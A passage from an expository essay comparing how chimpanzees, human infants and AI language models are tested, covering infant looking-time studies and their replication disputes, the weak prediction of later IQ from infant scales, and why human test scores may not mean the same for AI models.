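| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
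| Pointing at a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

If a publisher turned the physical tasks alone into an IQ test, with these children as the norm group, the average chimpanzee would score 100. No one could tell from that score that the children would soon learn to read and the chimpanzees would not. Including the social tasks makes the difference between the children and the chimpanzees clear.

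The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration. The overall figure averages three scales, and this task makes up a whole scale by itself, with only three trials. Without it, the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees about 48%, shrinking the gap from 38 points to 20. Guessing also affects the comparison, because participants could succeed by chance on most of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones.

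People also designed the tasks and gave them to the apes, which could favour children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier work with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether an ape dealt with a human or another ape. Boesch (2020) argues in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* that a well-known study of seven captive chimpanzees can't support conclusions about the species because the animals lived in unusual conditions. That concern applies less to the apes Herrmann and colleagues tested, which lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in surroundings the researchers considered the richest available to captive apes.

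*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, and also followed 44 young apes for three years. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes were still at the level of two-year-olds. A single test at age two would have missed this difference in development.

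Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills. But the children also beat the apes on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, so the researchers concede that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Even a test battery designed to find what apes lack can thus reveal a gap without showing which ability explains it.

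### Differences between species and within them

A psychologist could not have predicted the gap by studying how children differ from one another if the gap comes from something nearly all children share, as nearly all runners have legs.

Factor analysis makes the point more exact. If chimpanzees and children differed only in how much they had of one general factor, the average gap on each task would be

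gap = loading × difference in the factor

If the children were two standard deviations ahead on the factor, they would lead by 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations on tasks with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. They would also lead on every other task that depended on the factor. The real results did not fit this pattern. The species tied on the physical tasks overall, chimpanzees were far better with the stick, and children were far better at learning from a demonstration.

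Herrmann's group then asked whether abilities are organised alike within each species. Their 2010 follow-up, *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, analysed 15 tasks in 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The children also had separate physical and social factors, while the chimpanzees had only one other factor. So the children's social skills varied together and partly independently of their physical skills, but the analysis found no such separate grouping in chimpanzees. This finding concerns variation among individuals and does not depend on the chimpanzees' low social average.

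Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, dispute the view that species differ in specialised skills. They argue that the differences are largest on the abilities most closely tied to a general factor. They add that in people, the general factor g seems to be involved even in problems, such as detecting cheats, that other psychologists assign to special-purpose mechanisms. However, their G summarises differences between species, so it is a separate quantity from g, which summarises differences between individual people. G could explain much of the difference between a lemur and a chimpanzee and still leave out any ability that all primates share.

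Newer work makes it even harder to apply a human scale to apes. For *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable differences between individuals predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group membership did, so the tasks measured something real about each animal. But an ape that did well on one social task was not especially likely to do well on another, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, although such scores correlate in people. If that holds for other social tasks, an ape's average "social" score combines several unrelated skills, and two apes with the same average may be good at different things.

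## What infants learn about the world and how it is measured

The children who tied with chimpanzees on the physical tasks were two and a half years old and had already built much of their understanding of the world. They saw separate objects where the eye receives only patches of colour, expected a toy hidden in a box to still exist, treated people as having aims, and picked words out of speech. They had also sorted animals and furniture into kinds, sometimes before they knew the names. Babies can't follow instructions or explain their answers, so psychologists infer all this from where babies look, how long they listen and what they reach for.

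### Objects

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as one thing or two. Babies watched a rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two short pieces. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had seen a single rod before and found the pieces new. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, they showed no preference, so they were apparently relying on the two ends moving together. In a similar test by Alan Slater and colleagues in 1990, newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen only the two visible ends.

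In an experiment published in 1987, Renée Baillargeon tested whether babies expect hidden objects to persist. Babies watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge through a full 180 degrees until they were used to it. The experimenter then placed a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 112 degrees, where the box would have blocked it. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished. Babies of four and a half months looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to the full swing. At three and a half months, only babies who had quickly lost interest in the swinging screen before the box was introduced looked longer at the impossible event.

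In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that babies may just like more movement. They skipped the stage in which babies get used to the full swing, and found that five-month-olds looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box. But in Baillargeon's control, babies who had got used to the full swing had no preference between the two movements when the box was absent, so a liking for movement doesn't easily explain the original result.

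### Agents, numbers, words and kinds

Babies also interpret some movements as aimed at something. Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the new toy than when it took a new path to the old toy. They seemed to have paid more attention to which toy was the goal than to the path of the hand. This pattern disappeared when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

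Infants' sense of number is approximate. Fei Xu and Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, with the dots' size and spacing controlled. By about nine months, babies can distinguish numbers in a 2:3 ratio, such as 8 and 12.

Finding words in speech is hard because speakers rarely pause between them. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported in 1996 that eight-month-olds can use statistics to find them. They played babies two minutes of unbroken synthetic speech made of four nonsense words, such as "golabu" and "tupiro", in random order but never the same word twice in a row. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, so "la" always came after "go". At the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so each possible next syllable had a probability of 1/3. Nothing else marked the boundaries.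 Afterwards, 24 babies listened for an average of 6.8 seconds to words from the stream and 7.6 seconds to sequences that straddled a boundary. The difference is small, but the babies could have produced it only by keeping track of which syllables went together.

Infants form categories even earlier. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed three- and four-month-olds photographs of 12 cats, two at a time, and then a new cat beside a dog. The babies looked longer at the dog. But babies who had seen 12 dogs did not look longer at a cat, apparently because the dogs varied so much in appearance that a cat fell within their range. This suggests the babies were learning the range of some visual features. Benson-Tilsen's example, the concept of a chair, requires much more, including knowing what a chair is for, and no three-month-old has shown that kind of understanding.

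### What a longer look means

An impossible event is usually also unfamiliar, so infants may look longer at it for either reason. Experimenters try to separate the two by making the impossible event look more familiar than the possible one, as Baillargeon did. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, in which a character jumps over a barrier to reach a goal. The barrier then changes, and the character either takes a new, sensible path or repeats the jump, which now wastes effort.

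They pooled 76 studies of objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, and calculated two differences in looking time:

surprise effect = first unexpected event − first expected event

novelty effect = first expected event − last event before the test

The surprise effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect 1.7 seconds. The novelty effect was larger in studies that let babies watch until they lost interest, and in babies who lost interest more markedly, but neither factor made a difference to the surprise effect. Only the surprise effect was smaller in studies of older infants. If surprise were only a reaction to new sights, the same conditions should strengthen or weaken both effects, so these differences are good evidence that something besides visual novelty holds babies' attention, though they don't show what it is.

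The effect is also small, about 0.29 standard deviations, and the studies averaged 25 babies each, so a typical study would often miss it. If researchers publish only the studies that find an effect, the published average will be too high. One of the tests Kunin and colleagues ran showed signs of this bias for the surprise effect, and another did not.

Looking times are also hard to interpret because babies sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new. *What's in a looking time preference?* examines this variation across many studies. An experimenter who hasn't predicted which preference to expect can count either as success, which doubles the chance of a false positive.

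The ManyBabies consortium, a network of over 800 researchers, began in 2015 to repeat well-known infant studies in many laboratories at once. Its first project, run in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with them. A later project, described by Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) in *ManyBabies 3*, tested whether babies can learn abstract rules. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-olds could learn a pattern, such as the ABA in "ga ti ga", and recognise it in syllables they had never heard. Fifteen of 16 babies listened longer when the pattern changed. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, list *ManyBabies 3* among three projects with results that were null or even opposite to the prediction. They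 add that a longer look might mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between these.

### The helper and the hinderer

A dispute over a puppet show illustrates how much a result can depend on details of the method. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. After two failed attempts, either one shape pushed the climber up from below or another pushed it down from above. Each baby then chose between the two shapes. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. When a block without eyes replaced the climber, babies had no preference between the two shapes, so they weren't just drawn to upward movement. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties,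 and suggested that this ability might be universal and unlearned.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so babies saw bouncing only when the helper had been there. They also thought babies might dislike seeing the shapes collide. They filmed new versions in which the climber bounced at the top, at the bottom or at both, and babies favored the shape that was present when the climber bounced. In a version without bouncing, seven of eight babies preferred a neutral shape to the helper. If babies valued helping, they should have chosen the helper in every version.

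Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf's 2012 videos had hidden the climber's goal. In the original, the climber's pupils were glued so that it gazed uphill, and it slowed down as if struggling. In the 2012 videos its pupils were loose and often pointed downhill, and it moved at a steady speed. Hamlin therefore tested gaze and bouncing separately. Most babies chose the helper when the climber gazed uphill and did not bounce, but they split evenly when its pupils were loose and it bounced. Hamlin also showed a new group of babies the 2012 videos with the bounce at the top. They did not prefer the helper, although Scarf's babies had, so bouncing alone did not reliably attract babies. Across these experiments, Hamlin analysed 98 babies and excluded another 53, mostly because of fussiness, procedural errors or failure to choose.

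| Experiment | What happened on the hill | Babies choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at the top | 12 of 16 |
| | Bounce at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
| | Bounce at both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin | Original videos | 20 of 24 |
| | 2012 videos, bounce at the top | 9 of 24 |
| | Uphill gaze, no bounce | 19 of 25 |
| | Loose pupils, bounce at the top | 12 of 25 |

Other laboratories had trouble getting the original result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate it with a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box, and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill scenario again, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Their infants were older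 than the original ones and watched animated videos, so the comparison was imperfect.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and dozens of colleagues, including Hamlin, reports the largest test. Across 37 laboratories, researchers tested more than a thousand babies and obtained usable data from over 500. About 49% chose the helper. McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the idea was wrong, the procedure failed to bring out the preference, or something else interfered, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

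The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the research up to this point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and recommends that people who test AI do the same kind of adversarial checking. A later study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), used a different show, in which one rabbit returns a bear's ball and another runs off with it. Twenty-two of 24 babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit. When one rabbit behaved inconsistently once in five turns, the babies' preference was too weak to distinguish reliably from chance.

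An updated meta-analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and estimates that 64% of infants prefer kind characters. Larger samples gave smaller effects, and live shows gave different results from films. The pooled figure probably overstates the preference, given the results from 37 laboratories that followed one agreed plan. Some shows may still produce a real effect, but the hill show no longer provides good evidence for it.

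Even if the 64% figure were reliable, it would be weak evidence about whether all babies have the ability. Perhaps only 28% of babies understand helping and always choose the helper, while the rest pick at random (0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64). Or every baby might understand it a little and choose the helper 64% of the time. A single choice from each baby can't distinguish these possibilities. Most infant experiments have this problem, including the ones on objects, so the claim that nearly everyone acquires these abilities is based mainly on watching older children.

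### How much is built in

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who founded much of this field, thought babies begin with little more than reflexes, such as sucking and grasping, and a general ability to adapt them. In his view, babies learn that objects continue to exist by acting on things. Before about eight months, babies do not lift a cloth to find a toy they have just seen covered. For some months afterwards, babies who have found the toy several times under one cloth look there again even after watching someone hide it under another. Piaget took this to mean that they did not yet think of the object as separate from their own actions.

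An experiment with Velcro mittens supports part of this account. Three-month-olds are too young to grasp well, so Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave them mittens that picked up toys on contact. After a few minutes' practice, the babies responded to the reaching hand in Woodward's test as older babies do. Babies who took the test before trying the mittens did not.

Baillargeon's result challenges Piaget's account, because the babies she tested seemed to expect hidden objects to persist months before they could search for them. Spelke explains this with the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that infants begin with built-in systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. On this view, babies don't have to discover that objects hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another by contact. They learn many details later, and language helps them combine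 knowledge from the separate systems. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around these systems, though according to Mitchell's essay, researchers still dispute whether the concepts are innate.

Researchers can raise chicks, but not babies, with almost no experience of objects to test whether they still expect objects to persist out of sight. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara kept newly hatched chicks with a single object that never went out of sight. When the object later disappeared behind one of two screens, the chicks went to the screen that was big enough to hide it. A brain can evidently have such expectations without learning them, at least in a bird that has to walk and feed itself within days, whereas human babies have months to learn.

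Alison Gopnik compares children to scientists. In her view, they start with some ideas about the world, but evidence can overturn any of them, and children learn mainly through a powerful general ability to work out causes. In one of her experiments with David Sobel, a machine lit up and played music when certain blocks touched it. After hearing that one such block was a "blicket", young children tended to give the name to other blocks that set off the machine, even if they looked different. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found a hint of experimenting in much younger children. Eleven-month-olds who saw a toy car apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who saw it apparently float in the air tended to drop it. The result fits Gopnik's view, but it also fits Spelke's, because the babies must already have expected the car to behave differently.

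Other critics doubt that there is so much to explain in early infancy. Marshall Haith complained in 1998 that psychologists were reading elaborate thoughts into simple looks. Spelke answered that simpler explanations must be tested too, and Scarf and colleagues designed their bouncing experiment to do that. Linda Smith and colleagues found that babies stopped making the hiding error Piaget described if an adult stood them up before the object was hidden in the second place, which suggests that the error depends heavily on habits of reaching and posture. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex hardly controls a newborn's eye and head movements, so psychologists should not treat these movements as signs of adult-like thought.

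People who gain their sight late provide evidence that doesn't depend on timing babies' looks. Pawan Sinha's group in India studied three people, blind from early life, who gained useful sight between the ages of 7 and 29, two through cataract surgery and one through glasses. At first they saw overlapping shapes as fragments, but they could pick out objects that moved. Months later they could also separate many still objects. Movement seems to help people start separating objects, as it did for the four-month-olds watching the rod, and much of the ability to separate still objects seems to come with experience.

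All these camps expect healthy children in ordinary surroundings to end up seeing objects, following people's aims and understanding speech. They disagree about how children develop these abilities, which matters less for test scores than for whether a machine could gain the same abilities from a child's experience alone.

### Whether babies differ

Babies differ a great deal in universal abilities, although Premise 2 of the argument is that people hardly differ in them. Infant tests are designed to measure these differences. The best known are the Bayley Scales, which the psychologist Nancy Bayley published in 1969. They include tasks such as finding a hidden toy, which tests for older people leave out. Such tasks stop being useful once nearly all children can do them. For example, about half of healthy babies can walk alone at 12 months, but nearly all can by the age of two.

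Test scores from the first six months of life barely predict later IQ, which suggests that these tests don't measure an early form of it. In a 1979 review of older studies, Robert McCall found a median correlation of about 0.06 between these scores and IQ at ages 8 to 18. The correlation rose to about 0.5 for tests at 19 to 30 months, when much of the testing involves language.

The Bayley predicts later scores better for children born very early or very small. A 2013 meta-analysis of such children found a correlation of about 0.61 between their Bayley mental scores and later cognitive scores. Some of these children have lasting brain damage, which lowers both scores, so including them raises the correlation, just as including blind people in a sample allowed factor analysis to detect sight. Predictions for individual children can still be badly wrong. Maureen Hack and colleagues followed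 about 200 children who had weighed under a kilogram at birth. At 20 months, 39% scored below 70 on the Bayley, but at eight years only 16% scored below 70 on an intelligence test.

How quickly a baby gets bored predicts later IQ better than the early Bayley does. In a habituation test, the experimenter shows the same picture repeatedly and measures how fast the baby's looking declines, then often shows a new picture to see whether interest returns. Meta-analyses by McCall and Michael Carriger in 1993 and by Michael Kavšek in 2004 both found an average correlation of a little under 0.4 between such measures and later IQ. The measures therefore account for about 14% of the variance in later IQ, which is modest but impressive for a test that takes a few minutes.

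Many looking-time experiments also begin with habituation. In the studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled, babies who habituated more strongly reacted more to new sights, but no more to impossible or senseless events. The part of infant looking that predicts IQ may have little to do with whether babies expect objects to persist. This would support the argument, because what ranks people would already be largely separate from world construction in the first year. But nobody has shown this directly, and the measures are poorly suited to testing it.

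The trouble is that a baby who looks longer at something today may not do so next week. Psychologists describe this consistency as reliability:

reliability = real differences ÷ (real differences + noise)

Both quantities on the right are variances, so reliability can be low either because the noise is large or because babies hardly differ. If every baby expected hidden objects to persist to exactly the same degree, reliability would be zero, even if the group clearly looked longer at the impossible event. Low reliability also makes real relationships harder to detect. McMillan and colleagues report that babies' preference for infant-directed speech did not predict their later vocabulary, but say the result is hard to interpret because the preference is measured so unreliably.

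Some differences between babies seem to be real. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson reported in 2021 that babies who looked longest at an apparently impossible event at 11 months also tended to look longest at a different one at 17 months. Research on social reasoning is more mixed. According to *Variability in social reasoning*, some studies find that babies share the same expectations about helpers and hinderers, while others find individual differences.

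### Slow development and lasting absence

A child who lacks an ability at one age may still develop it later. Adele Diamond tested 25 babies every two weeks on Piaget's hiding task, varying how long they had to wait before reaching. At seven and a half months, a delay of under two seconds made them search in the wrong place. By 12 months, it took over ten seconds. Babies of the same age differed widely, but they all improved in the same way, tolerating about two more seconds of delay each month. Similarly, healthy children take their first independent steps anywhere from about 8 to 18 months, and late walkers usually go on to walk normally.

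Most of the variation that infant scales measure is probably of this kind, which helps explain why early scores predict so little. This leaves premise 2 largely intact for adults, if the premise is about whether they have an ability. But infant research is a poor way to find out how often an ability never arrives. Hamlin and Scarf's team both recruited only full-term babies, as most laboratories do, and Kunin and colleagues think most of the infants in their 76 studies were probably White and from North America or Western Europe. The first ManyBabies project used recordings in North American English, and babies growing up with that dialect showed a stronger preference for the recordings than babies learning other languages did.

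An ability can also be missing without anyone noticing. About one person in 50 has lifelong trouble recognising faces, despite having normal eyesight and no known brain injury, and many of them have ordinary IQs. They recognise friends by hair, voice or walk, and some learn only as adults that other people do it differently.

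## Whether a test score means the same for an AI as for a person

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen argues that language models, too, can lack an ability without their readers noticing. The example is category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. People who talk well about it almost always have an intuitive grasp of the objects involved. They can recognise a structure in a new setting, or change one of its properties and have some sense of what would follow. Benson-Tilsen thinks a language model could produce the same sentences without this grasp, and calls the step from words to understanding a "broken inference".

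Benson-Tilsen blames training, because developers optimise models for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well covered by examples. Some of the best signs of understanding are slow to appear and hard to score, so a model can do very well on the tasks it was optimised for without showing many of those signs.

### Equal evidence and unequal conclusions

Bayes' rule shows how the same answer can justify confidence in one speaker and doubt about another:

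posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone hears the answer, that a speaker understands the subject, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a speaker who understands would give a good answer, divided by the chance that a speaker who doesn't would give one.

Suppose 90% of examinees who understand category theory would pass an oral exam on it, and 10% of those who don't would pass by luck or bluff. A pass then multiplies the odds that an examinee understands the subject by 9, the likelihood ratio. If an examiner thinks a graduate student is 90% likely to understand it, a pass raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 99%. If the same examiner thinks an AI is only 10% likely to understand it, an identical pass raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%.

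Two more independent passes would close this gap by bringing the AI to 81 to 1 as well. But Benson-Tilsen's explanation is mostly about the likelihood ratio. A model that has read thousands of good answers may often pass without understanding. If the chance of that is 80% instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The AI would then need 56 independent passes to reach 81 to 1, and the passes wouldn't be independent, because the same reading would help with every exam.

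Benson-Tilsen adds that people impressed by a language model conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected, but that they should also conclude that the task takes less intelligence than they thought. In the formula, the second conclusion raises the chance of a good answer without understanding.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) goes further and calls it a logical fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. Roitblat is right that we can't deduce the method from a success, but the success is still evidence for one method to the extent that the other possible methods would have failed.

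For people, we know a good deal about those other possibilities. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as right or wrong, and write f* for the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S with this property:

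if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

An exam shows that a person has a concept only if no one could pass it with any of the misunderstandings people might have. A machine might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and it could still pass the exam.

To find out whether this happens, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples they were given, where guessing would get half wrong. All seven models are now old. Students can memorise definitions too, so a correct definition may be weaker evidence that a person understands a concept than the argument assumes.

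### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing scores across groups, which they call measurement invariance. It requires that takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply William Meredith's 1993 definition to AI:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score on an item, ξ is the ability, y is any level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the cumulative distribution of the score. Once we know a test taker's ability, also knowing the test taker's group should not change the score we expect.

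The condition fails when one group has a second way to pass. Suppose people can pass a certain kind of item only by reasoning, but an AI also has an 80% chance of having seen the answer in its training data. Its chance of passing is

P(AI) = 0.8 + 0.2 × P(person)

where P(person) is the chance for a person who reasons equally well. If their ability matches the item's difficulty, the person passes 50% of the time and the AI 90%. If their ability is four logits lower, the person passes 1.8% of the time and the AI still passes 80%. A tester who converted that 80% into an ability with the human formula would place the AI 1.4 logits above the item's difficulty, when its reasoning is really four below.

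The arithmetic would be the same if the second route were an excellent method that people don't have. So a failure of invariance shows that the score means something different in the two groups, but not which group has the better method.

Researchers usually check for invariance by comparing each item's factor loading in the two groups. Sühr and colleagues gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in their answers to it. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

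This is poor evidence about ability tests, because personality items have no right answers and 100 runs of one model differ only through randomness in word choice, whereas 470 people differ in character. Still, other questionnaires have had similar trouble. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

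Jung's result is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Sühr and colleagues use Borsboom's strict definition: a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A correlation with other tests is not enough. They point out that if a new benchmark of "general intelligence" agrees with the old ones, all of them might be measuring how much computing power went into training.

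### Children and models on the same six tasks

For abilities, the best direct comparison comes from June 2026. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared 22 models that accept both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks were:

- vocabulary and sentence understanding, in which the taker matches words or sentences to pictures
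- mathematics, from recognising numbers to fractions
- theory of mind, which involves working out what characters in a story believe or feel
- matrix reasoning, in which the taker picks the missing piece of a pattern
- mental rotation, in which the taker decides which of two shapes is a turned copy and which is a mirror image

Broadly the same tasks were hard for models and children, and the more accurate models matched the children's pattern of difficulty more closely. But even the best commercial models matched it less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Each of these correlations is based on only six tasks.

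Agreement about individual items was much weaker. Within each task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions, while counting objects in a picture was the hardest kind of maths item for the models. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, and models did better with solid ones. These differences matter because invariance in the Rasch model requires each item to be equally difficult for both groups. However, item difficulty in maths could not be correlated for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they got every usable item right.

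On mental rotation, all the models, including the commercial ones, scored close to chance. This is obvious from the individual task scores, but an average of the six tasks could hide it, since strong vocabulary and maths scores would make up for the weak one.

We should be careful about what we conclude from this failure. Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the task is not beyond all machines. The three commercial models, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, and the researchers shrank the images and capped answer length. Wording also affects scores, at least for small models, one of which scored from 28% to 57% on maths depending on the prompt.

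In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models tended to choose the same wrong answers as less able children, and larger models' mistakes were closer to those of abler children. On these tasks, a low score may mean something similar for a model and a child, even if they arrived at their answers differently.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A score also doesn't always show how a test taker reached the right answer. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles like those in ARC, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People did far better on them than machines did at the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4.

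Two years later the gap had closed, at least when models received the puzzles as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group gave 480 of the puzzles to three models released in the first half of 2025 and asked each model to state the rule as well as produce the answer. They compared the results with unpublished answers from people in the 2023 study.

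| Taker | Form of the puzzle | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | about 19% |
| People | Images | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The text version replaces each colour with an arbitrary number, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. That rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers rather than on which colour is in the middle.

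In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell writes that in the study by Beger and colleagues, models with a right answer stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. The human figure is uncertain because for about 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. About 74% of their right answers came with a clearly intended rule, which is roughly nine in ten of those the researchers could classify. If many of the unclassified rules were unintended, the difference between people and models would shrink a lot.

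People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have sorted the colours by number. Nobody has given people the text version, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they saw it. But they argue that developers have used scores on the text version to claim humanlike reasoning, so it is fair to ask how models get those scores.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the answer followed from the stated rule. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so models do not always have one settled method for each puzzle.

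On the image puzzles, someone who looked only at the answers would have underestimated the models' grasp of the concepts, whereas on the text puzzles they would have overestimated it. o3 got only 29% of the image puzzles right, even when it could run code, but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often had trouble with simple things such as working out the size of the grid.

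### What testers should do

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving AI human tests. They compare giving an AI such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot was dead. They want new tests for traits that matter in AI, developed as carefully as psychologists develop human tests. They admit that this is hard, because it isn't clear what population an AI test should represent, whether one model counts as an individual or a population, or how to keep any test valid when models change so fast. They don't object to keeping benchmarks for ranking models.

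Their argument is strong against statements such as "this model has an IQ of 130", which require the score to measure the same underlying trait in people and models. It has less force against criterion-referenced claims, which are about whether a system can do a specific task. If a system reliably multiplies large numbers, we can say it has that ability without establishing measurement invariance or knowing how it does the multiplication. Dropping human tests would also lose some useful evidence about where models fail. LEVANTE's tasks come from children's tests, and the models' trouble with mental rotation is worth knowing about whatever trait the task measures in children.

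Mitchell would keep testing AI on human abilities but borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. The classic warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 decided the ability was genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

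Mitchell draws six principles from this kind of work. Testers should watch for their tendency to see human traits in other things, and should design controls that could prove their favourite explanation wrong. They should vary the items, ask how the taker got the answer, and separate the ability from the other demands of the task. Finally, they should study the mistakes and publish disappointing results. In one experiment, Mitchell varied a set of letter puzzles by shuffling the alphabet or replacing letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and its early successors did much worse.

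These controls suit the problem well because each can lower the chance that a test-taker passes without the ability, which raises the likelihood ratio. But they can be slow. The dispute over whether babies prefer helpers took nearly two decades, and a model can be out of date in months.

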